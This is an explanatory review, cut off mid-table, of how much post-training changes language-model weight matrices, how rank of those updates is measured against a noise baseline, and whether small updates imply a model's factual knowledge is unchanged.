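# How small and how low-rank are the weight changes made by post-training, and do they leave a model's knowledge as it was?

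## What is a weight update, and why might its size tell us whether knowledge changed?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at a time to make the words that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then trains it further to make it an assistant. Researchers can measure how much post-training changes the weights, and some have taken a small change as a sign that the model's knowledge stayed the same.

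Post-training usually proceeds in steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of requests. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to those choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

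Many developers publish a model's weights from both before and after post-training, under names such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A few also publish checkpoints from in between. Anyone can download two of these checkpoints and subtract one set of weights from the other.

Most of the weights they subtract are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. A typical language model is a stack of layers, and each layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every word it is processing. A weight matrix turns one such list into another. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) covers seven matrices per layer. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between word positions, and three are in the MLP, which processes each position separately. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 168 of these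 matrices. The square ones have 896 rows and 896 columns, or about 800,000 weights each.

The weight update, written ΔW, is the post-trained matrix minus the matrix it started from. Every matrix in the model has its own.

### A small update worked by hand

Suppose a matrix W has only two rows and two columns, and post-training changes it like this:

```
W = | 10   0   |    ΔW = | 0.3  0.1 |    W + ΔW = | 10.3  0.1 |
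    |  0   0.2 |         | 0.1  0.3 |             |  0.1  0.5 |
```

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For ΔW, the squared entries are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. Their sum, known as the energy of the matrix, is 0.20, and its square root is about 0.45. The norm of W is almost exactly 10, so the relative update size, which is the norm of ΔW divided by the norm of W, is about 4.5 percent. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) averages this ratio over the weight arrays within a layer to compare base models with their post-trained versions.

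Size leaves out the shape of the change. For that, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction of input, writes to one direction of output, and has a strength, its singular value. The toy update splits into two:

```
| 0.3  0.1 |  =  | 0.2  0.2 |  +  |  0.1  -0.1 |
| 0.1  0.3 |     | 0.2  0.2 |     | -0.1   0.1 |
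```

The piece with equal entries turns the input (1, 1) into (0.4, 0.4), so its strength is 0.4. It turns (1, -1) into zeros. The piece with mixed signs turns (1, 1) into zeros and (1, -1) into (0.2, -0.2), so its strength is 0.2. The squared strengths, 0.16 and 0.04, add up to the energy of 0.20 found before. The stronger direction therefore accounts for 80 percent of the energy.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are above zero. This update has rank two, the most that a matrix of its shape can have. Without the weaker piece, it would have rank one, and the output for (1, -1) would be the same as before post-training. Rank interests people who study fine-tuning because it limits how many independent input directions an update can affect. A rank-ten update to a matrix with 896 columns can affect only ten, and it leaves the output for the remaining 886 unchanged.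 Altaf writes that a low-rank update suggests a small, targeted change and a full-rank update a diffuse one. Researchers also use "low-rank" more loosely, for a matrix in which a few directions dominate, and they measure this in several competing ways.

### Stated answers and represented facts

Pretraining stores facts in the weights. Several lines of research treat the MLP matrices as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the activations, such as a mention of Seattle, retrieves associated content, such as its being a city in the United States. If post-training hardly changes the weights, we would expect the facts to still be there.

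Asking a model questions before and after post-training is a poor way to tell whether its knowledge changed, because a base model's answers are a poor guide to what it has stored. Pretraining teaches the model to continue a text as its likely writer would, and likely writers repeat common errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is probable given the training text. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, answered that you may develop arthritis. When asked about smashing a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered with seven years of bad luck, while the smallest said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

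Lin and colleagues distinguish such errors from plain inability, as when GPT-3 gives 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A better-trained base model should get the multiplication right, but it may well get the mirror question wrong more often, since the superstition is what people write. *Truthful AI* (2021) also argues that GPT-3 probably makes such errors because it is good at its training objective, so a larger model with the same objective would still make them.

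When a model writes the superstition, its activations might still represent that it is false. In 2021 Lin and colleagues thought this hard to determine with the interpretability methods of the time, but researchers have since developed a fairly simple test. They give the model many true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The difference is a truth direction, and a good one separates new true statements from new false ones. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) find such directions in both base and post-trained models. A truth direction shows that the activations distinguish true statements from false ones, but does not by itself show that this distinction affects the model's answers.

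*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap between a model's internal and external knowledge precisely. For a question about the capital of France, it pairs every correct answer ("Paris", "the city of Paris") with each of several plausible wrong ones ("London"). Under a given scoring method, the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External knowledge uses scores based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal knowledge uses a score computed from the activations. A model has hidden knowledge when the internal score ranks answers better than every external one. The paper reports hidden knowledge in all three models tested, but those models had already been through post-training, so the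 finding doesn't show whether post-training created the gap or whether it was there before.

Suppose a base model writes that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, and the assistant made from it writes that there is no good evidence for this. Post-training may have changed what the network stores about knuckles and arthritis. Or the base model's activations may already have marked the claim as false, and post-training taught the model to write like a careful reference work instead of an average web page. A user sees the same correction either way. But if only the manner of answering changed, a prompt that brings back the old manner could also bring back the false claim, and a truth direction that researchers found in the base model should still work in the assistant.

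Here, "factual representations" means the internal activity and weights a model uses to retrieve a fact or to separate true statements from false ones. A shallow change leaves these representations as they were and alters only which of them the model expresses, and how. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a related dispute about abilities, over whether post-training makes behaviours that the base model could already produce more reliable or makes new ones possible. The paper warns against inferring the answer from the method's name, by assuming that SFT elicits abilities and reinforcement learning creates them, and the same caution applies to facts.

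In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known statement of the idea that post-training is mostly about expression, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, so they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples and had people compare its answers with those of other assistants. Their evidence concerned the quality of answers, not the size of ΔW. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that chat-style tasks call for mostly cosmetic changes anyway. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that the hypothesis never defines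 "knowledge" or "capabilities".

### From a small update to a shallow change

Others have looked to the weights for evidence that post-training is superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe a "parametric view", on which adapting a model is superficial because it requires changing only a few parameters. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the effective rank of weight matrices in base and post-trained models. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over its directions, and they found it nearly identical in the two. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions themselves, therefore retains the knowledge from pretraining, and is superficial.

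An unchanged effective rank seems to be weak evidence that a matrix's directions are unchanged. Swapping the 10 and the 0.2 in the toy matrix W preserves its singular values, and therefore its effective rank, but the matrix now amplifies the number it used to shrink.

Some engineering work uses milder versions of this reasoning. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls it "intuitive to assume" that fine-tuning adds less new information than pretraining, since it takes less computation, and uses this assumption to compress updates for storage. *Soro* (2026), a chatbot for Tajik, was trained with LoRA, which forces each update to have a low rank chosen in advance. Its developers cut that rank to 32 for instruction tuning, from 128 or 64 in the previous stage, partly because the dataset was small and partly because they assumed, without the training run testing it, that instruction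 tuning shapes output behaviour and does not add factual knowledge.

Spelled out in full, the inference from the weights to the facts has three premises:

1. The weight update from post-training is small and low-rank.
2. A small, low-rank update changes the model's computation only a little.
3. What little changes lies outside the factual representations.

If all three hold, post-training is a shallow change. But each can fail separately, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

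Small size and low rank are separate properties of an update, and both have to be measured. The toy update is small but has full rank. Adding 5 to every entry of W would be a rank-one update as large as W itself. Post-training could easily produce one property without the other, or both in some models and neither in others.

Even if an update is both small and low-rank, how much it changes the computation depends on the input. The stronger piece of the toy update, with 0.2 in every entry, has rank one and a relative size of 4 percent. Adding only this piece to W changes the output for the input (1, 0) from (10, 0) to (10.2, 0.2), a change of about 3 percent. For the input (0, 1), the output goes from (0, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4), which is more than twice as long, because W's original output was smaller than the addition. A real model also passes its activations through dozens of layers, where a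 small change can grow or die out.

Even a very small change in the computation might deeply change a model's knowledge of a particular fact. For example, the model could process nearly every text as before but place one city in the wrong country. Researchers can't tell from the norm of ΔW or its singular values what the affected directions are for, so they have to examine the activations and weights that carry facts in both the base model and its post-trained version.

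A large ΔW can also leave a model's knowledge unchanged. Wang reordered the hidden units in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. The layer still computed the same outputs, up to rounding error, even though the old and new matrices bore almost no resemblance to each other when compared entry by entry. So showing that a small update does not guarantee unchanged knowledge would not, by itself, show that post-training is deep.

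## How far does post-training move the weights?

Several researchers have calculated the relative update size for models with public weights. In most of the finished assistants they measured, post-training moved the weights by 0.5 to 16 percent of their size. The figure varies a lot between models, and even more between stages of post-training.

Researchers usually report the cosine between the old and new matrices alongside the relative update size. To compute it, they write out each matrix's entries as one long list, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two norms. The cosine is 1 if the new matrix is just the old one scaled up or down, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. For the toy matrix W, which moved by 4.5 percent, the cosine between W and W + ΔW is 0.9995.

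Cosines near 1 can make an update look smaller than it is. If c is the cosine and s is the new norm divided by the old norm, then

```
(relative update size)² = 1 + s² - 2sc
```

When the norm stays the same (s = 1), a cosine of 0.999 corresponds to a relative update size of 4.5 percent, and a cosine of 0.99 to 14 percent. The cosine ignores scaling, so doubling every weight leaves it at 1 even though the relative update size is 100 percent. Wang therefore reports both.

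### Base models and their instruct versions

Wang compared eight base models with the instruct versions their developers released. Llama models come from Meta, Gemma models from Google, and Mistral models from Mistral AI. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Cosine | Relative update size, range over layers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | above 0.999 | 0.4–1% | 0.6% |
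| Qwen2.5-3B | above 0.999 | 1–2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | above 0.999 | 1–2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | above 0.999 | 4–5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.998 | 4–5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.998–0.999 | 4–8% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.991–0.995 | 10–12% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.990–0.995 | 12–17% | 15.6% |

Post-training made small changes to nearly all of each network rather than rewriting a few layers, and the layers within each model changed by broadly similar amounts. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version have 339 weight arrays each, and only two, both short vectors, are identical in both versions. The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B have no identical arrays.

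The exact percentages deserve some caution because the preprint reports them inconsistently. Its abstract puts every distance below 0.13, but it also gives a figure of 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B. An appendix recomputes three of the averages and gets different values for what it describes as the same quantity: 1.6 percent for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 0.7 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and 12.2 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the ranking of models with similar values is uncertain.

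Altaf also measured Qwen2.5-0.5B and got 7.8 percent, compared with Wang's 4.5. The figures probably differ because Altaf looked only at the seven large matrices in each layer, while Wang averaged over all twelve arrays, five of which are short vectors. If the vectors hardly moved, including them in the average would lower Altaf's 7.8 percent to 4.6. If so, the large matrices in Wang's other models, which hold nearly all of a layer's weights, also moved somewhat further than the table suggests.

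Altaf's other pairs fall in the same broad range. The three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face, moved by 6.2 to 8.1 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B moved by 1.2 percent, Qwen3-0.6B by 12.7 percent and Qwen3-8B by 8.4 percent. Smaller models usually moved further than larger ones in the same family. The training recipe seems to matter at least as much as size, since Qwen3-8B moved several times as far as Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier model from the same company with almost as many weights.

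Some older releases had much larger weight updates. Wang found a relative update size of 61 percent for the first Gemma 2B model, released in February 2024, and 4.9 percent for its successor four months later. Mistral's figure fell from 14 percent for version 0.1 to 0.6 percent for version 0.3, while Llama's barely changed between Llama-2-7B (5.2 percent) and Llama-3.1-8B (4.5 percent). Wang describes the trend towards smaller updates as real but not universal, and the later Qwen3 models do not seem to continue it.

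Neither Wang nor Altaf measured a model above 8 billion parameters or one released in 2026. Wang used consumer graphics cards and notes that a 70-billion-parameter model would need datacentre hardware. The weights of larger models tended to change less, and this might continue at that scale, but post-training recipes differ so much that extrapolating would be unwise.

### Most of the movement happens in supervised fine-tuning

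The stages of post-training can be measured separately in OLMo 2 1B, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the checkpoints between the base model and the finished assistant. Altaf found that SFT moved the model's weights by 9.8 percent, DPO by a further 0.4 percent and reinforcement learning by 0.3 percent. The total update from the base model to the final assistant is the same size as the SFT update alone, to within a tenth of a percentage point.

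These numbers depend on having the right starting checkpoint, and Altaf nearly used the wrong one. The obvious choice was the main version of the base model on its download page. Its cosine with the SFT checkpoint was 0.00 across all 112 matrices, so the two did not even start training from the same random weights. The institute had also published checkpoints from the last phase of pretraining. As the parent, Altaf used the final checkpoint from the third run of that phase, which had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. The model's documentation does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf has not confirmed its cause with the developers.

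Without that check, the subtraction would have produced a ΔW that had little to do with post-training. For two unrelated matrices with equal norms, the formula above gives a relative size of about 141 percent, which should raise suspicion. But a researcher who looked only at the spectrum of the difference might have missed the error, because it resembled the spectrum of a real fine-tuning update.

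Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the same stages of OLMo 2 1B and got 0.085 percent for DPO and 0.053 percent for reinforcement learning, roughly a fifth of Altaf's values. The gap may arise because the two define the ratio differently. Altaf averages over the attention and MLP matrices, whereas Shiromani divides the norm of all the changes in the model by the norm of all its weights, including the large table that converts words into activations. By either definition, each stage changes the weights by less than half a percent.

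Shiromani also repeated the DPO stage twice from the released SFT checkpoint, using the published recipe but a different order of training examples each time. The repeats moved the weights by 0.0859 and 0.0855 percent, compared with 0.0852 percent for the released model. At least in this case, the recipe seems to move the weights about the same distance whatever the order of the examples.

The same split between stages appears in larger models. In a set of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that included Olmo-3-7B, Shiromani found that SFT moved the weights by 15 to 16 percent. Five runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo-3 base model moved them by only 0.06 to 0.15 percent. For comparison, two long stretches at the end of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining moved the weights by 37 to 38 percent, so SFT moved them about two fifths as far as a long stretch of pretraining did.

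These results cast doubt on one of Wang's explanations. Wang suggests that the Llama-3.2 models moved so far because Meta used more RLHF, and that Mistral-7B-v0.3 moved so little because its post-training was mostly SFT. In the models with published stages, SFT accounts for almost all of the movement and preference training for very little. Meta's recipe could be an exception, but a difference in the amount or intensity of SFT seems more plausible.

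### Continued pretraining moves the weights much further

Developers also make specialist models from finished base models. To make Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Alibaba continued pretraining the Qwen2.5-7B base model on a large amount of text, mostly code, and then applied SFT. It also used continued pretraining for its Qwen2.5-Math models. Specialists and instruct models share a starting point, but specialists are trained on far more data.

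The specialists are much further from the base model than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is. In Wang's comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the base model, while the four specialists have similarities between 0.53 and 0.75. Altaf measured three specialists, including two of Wang's, and found updates about as large as the weights themselves.

| Specialist | Cosine (Wang) | Relative update size (Wang) | Relative update size (Altaf) |
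|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | – | – | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.704 | 36% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.752 | 31% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.637 | 83% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.526 | 47% | 156% |

Wang's preprint contradicts itself about Coder-7B. Its table gives a relative size of 0.831, but its text says that all four specialists fall between 0.30 and 0.47. The table is probably right, because a cosine of 0.637 implies a relative size of 0.85 if the norm did not change. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) provide a rough independent check in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*. In 7-billion-parameter models from the same family, they found that the code update was 70 times as large as the post-training updates they used, and the mathematics update 82 times as large. Seventy times Wang's 1.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct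 is 105 percent, which is closer to the table's 83 percent than to the text's range of 30 to 47 percent.

The other three sizes in Wang's table look too low. By the formula, a single matrix with cosine c must have a relative size of at least the square root of 1 − c², however its norm changes. For a cosine of 0.704, the minimum is 0.71, twice Wang's figure for Coder-1.5B. Averaging over many matrices can give a value below this minimum, but one so far below it would require some matrices to change almost completely while others hardly changed.

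Wang may have used two versions of the ratio. One of the preprint's other tests uses a "symmetric" ratio, which seems to divide by the sum of the two norms and so gives about half the usual value. Doubling the three low figures gives 72, 61 and 94 percent, which fit their cosines much better and bring Coder-1.5B closer to Altaf's 92 percent. Wang's and Altaf's figures for Math-1.5B still differ. Altaf's 156 percent is higher than unrelated weights of unchanged size would give, so the matrices must have grown as well as changed direction.

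Despite these problems, the comparison clearly shows that post-training usually leaves weights close to their starting point, while heavy continued pretraining moves them far from it. Starting from a finished base model therefore does not guarantee a small update. The specialists differ from the instruct models in both the content and the amount of their training, so the comparison cannot show which of the two caused the larger movement. It therefore does not establish that the specialists moved further because they learned new facts, and it gives no lower limit on how far weights have to move for a model to learn or lose a fact.

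### Reading knowledge from distance

Wang tested whether larger updates come with larger changes in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Across the eight pairs, the correlation between relative update size and the gain in MMLU score was 0.819. Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had the smallest updates, showed no gain or lost less than two points. The two Llama-3.2 models and Gemma-2-2B, which had the largest updates, gained five to nine points.

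Wang suggests that more aggressive post-training moves the weights further and also adds some raw knowledge to the model. If so, the larger updates were not shallow. But the correlation is based on only eight models, six of them from two families. Even if all eight were independent, a standard 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from about 0.27 to 0.97. The models also differ in architecture, size and training data all at once. Wang used only 30 questions per subject, which adds noise of about 1.2 points to each score.

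MMLU gains are also ambiguous. A base model may know the answer but handle the exam format badly, and post-training could raise its score by fixing only that. Small models may have more to gain from this, and the three that gained most have between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The correlation could therefore mean that post-training added knowledge, improved how models express knowledge they already had, or both.

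Other researchers have argued in the opposite direction, inferring unchanged knowledge from similar weights. In *DOCS*, Min and Wang (2025), two researchers at Alibaba, introduced a similarity index for weight matrices. (This Wang is not the author of the eight-pair comparison.) Each column of a matrix holds the weights of one unit. For every column in the base model's matrix, they find the column in the instruct model's matrix with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, and then do the same in reverse. They fit a statistical curve to these highest similarities and use the curve's typical value as the index, which runs from 0 to 1.

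For the Yi-1.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 families, every matrix scored above 0.7 in a comparison of the base and instruct versions. Min and Wang concluded that the two versions "largely retain the same foundational knowledge", but they compared only weights and did not test the models' factual knowledge.

A high score does not guarantee that two matrices do the same thing. Min and Wang prove that doubling every weight in a matrix or shuffling its columns leaves the index at 1, though either edit, made to one matrix alone, would generally change what the layer computes. The high cosines of real instruct models show that they have not gone through such edits, but the index still has not been calibrated against knowledge. To interpret a score of 0.7, one would want to know how low the index falls for two models that demonstrably differ in the facts they hold.

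Evidence from DPO suggests that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much a model's internals or behaviour change. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the effects of giving a model a persona before and after each stage of post-training. In OLMo-3, the SFT and DPO stages changed these effects by similar amounts, 0.892 and 0.868 relative to their earlier size. Yet in Shiromani's measurements, released DPO stages moved the weights by at most about 0.1 percent and SFT stages by at least 15 percent, more than a hundred times as much. The persona result does not show that DPO changes how a model represents facts.

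Two models can also learn very different things even when their updates are the same size. Altaf ran DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B with real preference data, then again after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. Both updates had a norm of 1.37, but on new examples the first model favoured the preferred answer 65 percent of the time, while the second was at chance.

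## Is the weight update low-rank?

The weight update is not strictly low-rank. In the models researchers have measured, post-training changed nearly every matrix in almost all of its directions. But the change is far larger in a few directions than it would be in a random matrix, and an assistant often keeps much of its new ability when researchers discard the rest of the update. Some researchers have therefore called these updates high-rank and others low-rank, both with supporting measurements.

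### Five measures of rank

Plain rank is a poor guide to real updates because it counts even the tiniest singular values. Adding a trace of random noise to a rank-one matrix gives it full rank. Researchers use softer measures instead, and Altaf compares five. Write the singular values as σ₁, σ₂ and so on, strongest first. Let pᵢ be the share of the matrix's energy in direction i, which is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Let qᵢ be σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values themselves. Then:

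```
threshold count      =  how many σᵢ are at least 0.01 × σ₁
90% energy rank      =  smallest k for which p₁ + ... + pₖ ≥ 0.9
effective rank       =  exp( - Σ qᵢ log qᵢ )
participation ratio  =  1 / Σ pᵢ²
stable rank          =  Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²  =  1 / p₁
```

If a matrix has only one nonzero singular value, all five measures equal 1. If it has 100 equal singular values, the energy rank is 90 and the others are 100. Between these extremes, the measures can differ greatly.

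Take a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Its energy is 100 + 99 = 199.

- The cutoff for the threshold count is 0.1, and every singular value is above it, so the count is 100.
- Ninety percent of the energy is 179.1. The strongest direction supplies 100 and each of the others supplies 1, so it takes 80 of the others to get there. The energy rank is 81.
- The singular values add up to 109, so q is 10/109 for the strongest direction and 1/109 for each of the rest. The entropy is 4.48, and the effective rank is about 88.
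- The participation ratio is 199² / (100² + 99), or about 3.9.
- The stable rank is 199/100, or about 2.0.

So the same matrix has 100 directions by one measure and two by another. Three of the measures belong to a single family, the Rényi effective ranks:

```
R(α) = ( Σ pᵢ^α ) ^ ( 1 / (1 - α) )
```

A larger α puts more weight on the strongest directions. As α approaches 0, the formula gives the number of nonzero singular values, which the threshold count approximates. Setting α to 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting α grow without limit gives the stable rank.

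For any matrix, R(α) never increases as α rises. A stable rank far below the threshold count is therefore not evidence of structure, since a purely random matrix shows the same gap.

### The noise baseline

To tell whether a value is low, one has to know what it would be for a matrix with no structure. Suppose every entry of a matrix with m rows and n columns is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Its energy is close to mn, because each entry contributes 1 on average. If the matrix is large, its largest singular value is close to √m + √n. Dividing the energy by the square of the largest singular value gives

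```
stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²
```

For a square matrix this is n/4, a quarter of the maximum. The size of the random numbers makes no difference, because multiplying every entry by the same number leaves all five measures unchanged.

The theory behind this formula describes the whole spectrum of a large random matrix, so it also gives approximate values for the other four measures:

| Measure | One singular value of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | Random 100 × 100 matrix |
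|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | about 99 |
| 90% energy rank | 81 | about 51 |
| Effective rank | 88 | about 80 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | about 50 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | about 25 |

The example looks more spread out than noise by both energy rank and effective rank, even though half of its energy is in one direction. This happens because its other 99 singular values are all equal, while those of a square random matrix fall steadily towards zero. Someone who saw only the 81 or the 88 would conclude that the matrix had no dominant direction.

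For models that Altaf trained, the baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is noise in matrices of the right shapes. For released models, the baseline is one random matrix per weight matrix. The formula predicts a stable rank of 0.250 of the maximum for the square matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the random initialisations gave 0.251 and 0.252.

### A few strong directions and a long tail

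Altaf's single-author preprint from October 2026 applies all five measures to the same updates. In the main experiment, Altaf fine-tuned every weight matrix in the layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, making three passes over 10,000 instructions with answers. The table gives each measure as a fraction of the highest possible rank, averaged over the model's 168 matrices.

| Measure | SFT update | Pretrained weights | Noise | Update's distance below noise |
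|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.590 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.537 | 0.754 | 49% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.436 | 78% |

The update's measured rank depends heavily on an arbitrary cutoff for which singular values to count. Counting those above a hundredth of the largest puts the update at 97 percent of full rank, almost indistinguishable from noise. Raising the cutoff to a tenth of the largest puts the update at 79 percent and noise at 96.

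The update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. In the query matrices, which are part of attention and have 896 rows and columns, it is about 29, compared with about 226 for noise. The strongest direction holds 4.2 percent of the update's energy in an average matrix, seven times as much as in noise. The singular values drop quickly at first and then very slowly, and the many weak directions together hold most of the energy.

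Even without its strongest direction, the update has a stable rank of 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise, so a single outlier does not explain the result. The update is also more concentrated than the pretrained weights it was added to, although the two are about equal in one of the three kinds of MLP matrix.

Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models.

| Update | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
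|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, instruct | 0.971 | 0.086 | 0.354 |
| SmolLM2-360M, instruct | 0.964 | 0.039 | 0.356 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, instruct | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, post-trained | 0.989 | 0.124 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT stage | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 |
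| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.981 | 0.194 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.987 | 0.191 | 0.432 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 |

All thirteen have a threshold count above 90 percent and a stable rank well below that of noise. In an average matrix, between 22 and 243 directions are stronger than the strongest direction of a random matrix of the same size. The threshold counts for Qwen2.5-1.5B and the last two OLMo 2 stages are unreliable because many of the weak directions may come from rounding in the stored weights.

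The concentration varies a lot. The weight update in Alibaba's instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 0.280, almost three times that of Altaf's SFT run on the same base model, and Altaf does not know why. So a small experiment is an imperfect guide to the update that a developer's full recipe produces.

### Why earlier measurements seemed to disagree

Three earlier groups reached very different conclusions, mostly because each used a different measure.

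Rios, Dognin and colleagues at IBM (2025) calculated the plain rank of the weight updates in the instruct versions of the first Gemma 2B and of Mistral-7B-v0.3 in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*. In every layer of both models, the updates to the MLP matrices and to two of the four attention matrices had full rank. The ranks of Gemma's other attention updates were between 2 and 46 below the maximum of 2,048. Mistral's were mostly within 75 of the maximum of 4,096, though the query updates in the first two layers had ranks of 2,308 and 3,103.

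In Wang's measurements, Gemma's weights moved about a hundred times as far as Mistral's, so near-full rank occurs in both large and small updates. The one big exception to near-full rank was Gemma's embedding table, which converts words into activations. Its update had rank 97 out of 2,048. This could happen if post-training changed the table's entries for only about a hundred of its 256,000 words and word pieces, but Rios and colleagues do not report whether it did.

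In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Python code and measured the 90 percent energy rank. In one query matrix with 4,096 columns, about 2,000 directions held 90 percent of the weights' energy, and the update had a similar spectrum. A random square matrix of that size would need about 2,090 directions, so by this measure the update looks almost random.

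At the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the energy rank of the updates was already 10 to 100 times the rank people usually choose for LoRA. It rose with further training, was higher in the MLP than in attention, and seemed lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. Biderman and colleagues also showed that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix produces a spectrum like that of a fully fine-tuned matrix, and concluded that the fine-tuned spectrum was not extraordinary.

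However, they analysed only continued pretraining and caution that instruction tuning might produce lower-rank updates. Altaf's SFT run suggests the difference is not dramatic, since the update's energy rank was still 54 percent of the maximum after training on a few million tokens.

Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023), in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, called updates low-rank. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller language model, on the GLUE language-understanding tasks. They then divided each update's singular values by the largest one and found that they fell faster than those of the base weights or a random matrix, normalised the same way. Dividing by the largest singular value emphasises the strongest direction, much as stable rank does, so it is not surprising that Ryu and colleagues saw concentration where Biderman and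 colleagues saw little.

The models and training data also differed, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole disagreement. But Altaf found both results in a single update, so the measure could explain most of it.

### Instruction data leaves no special shape

If post-training mainly taught a model a style of answering, it might leave a compact and recognisable change in the weights. A concentrated SFT update no longer looks like evidence for this idea when it is compared with the updates from other kinds of training. Altaf made this comparison on two models, using the same optimiser settings and number of training tokens for each dataset. The datasets were instruction data, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each one in random order.

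| Training | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Python code, as many steps as SFT | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Wikipedia with scrambled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO after SFT | 0.053 | – |
| DPO after SFT, half the preferences swapped | 0.055 | – |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

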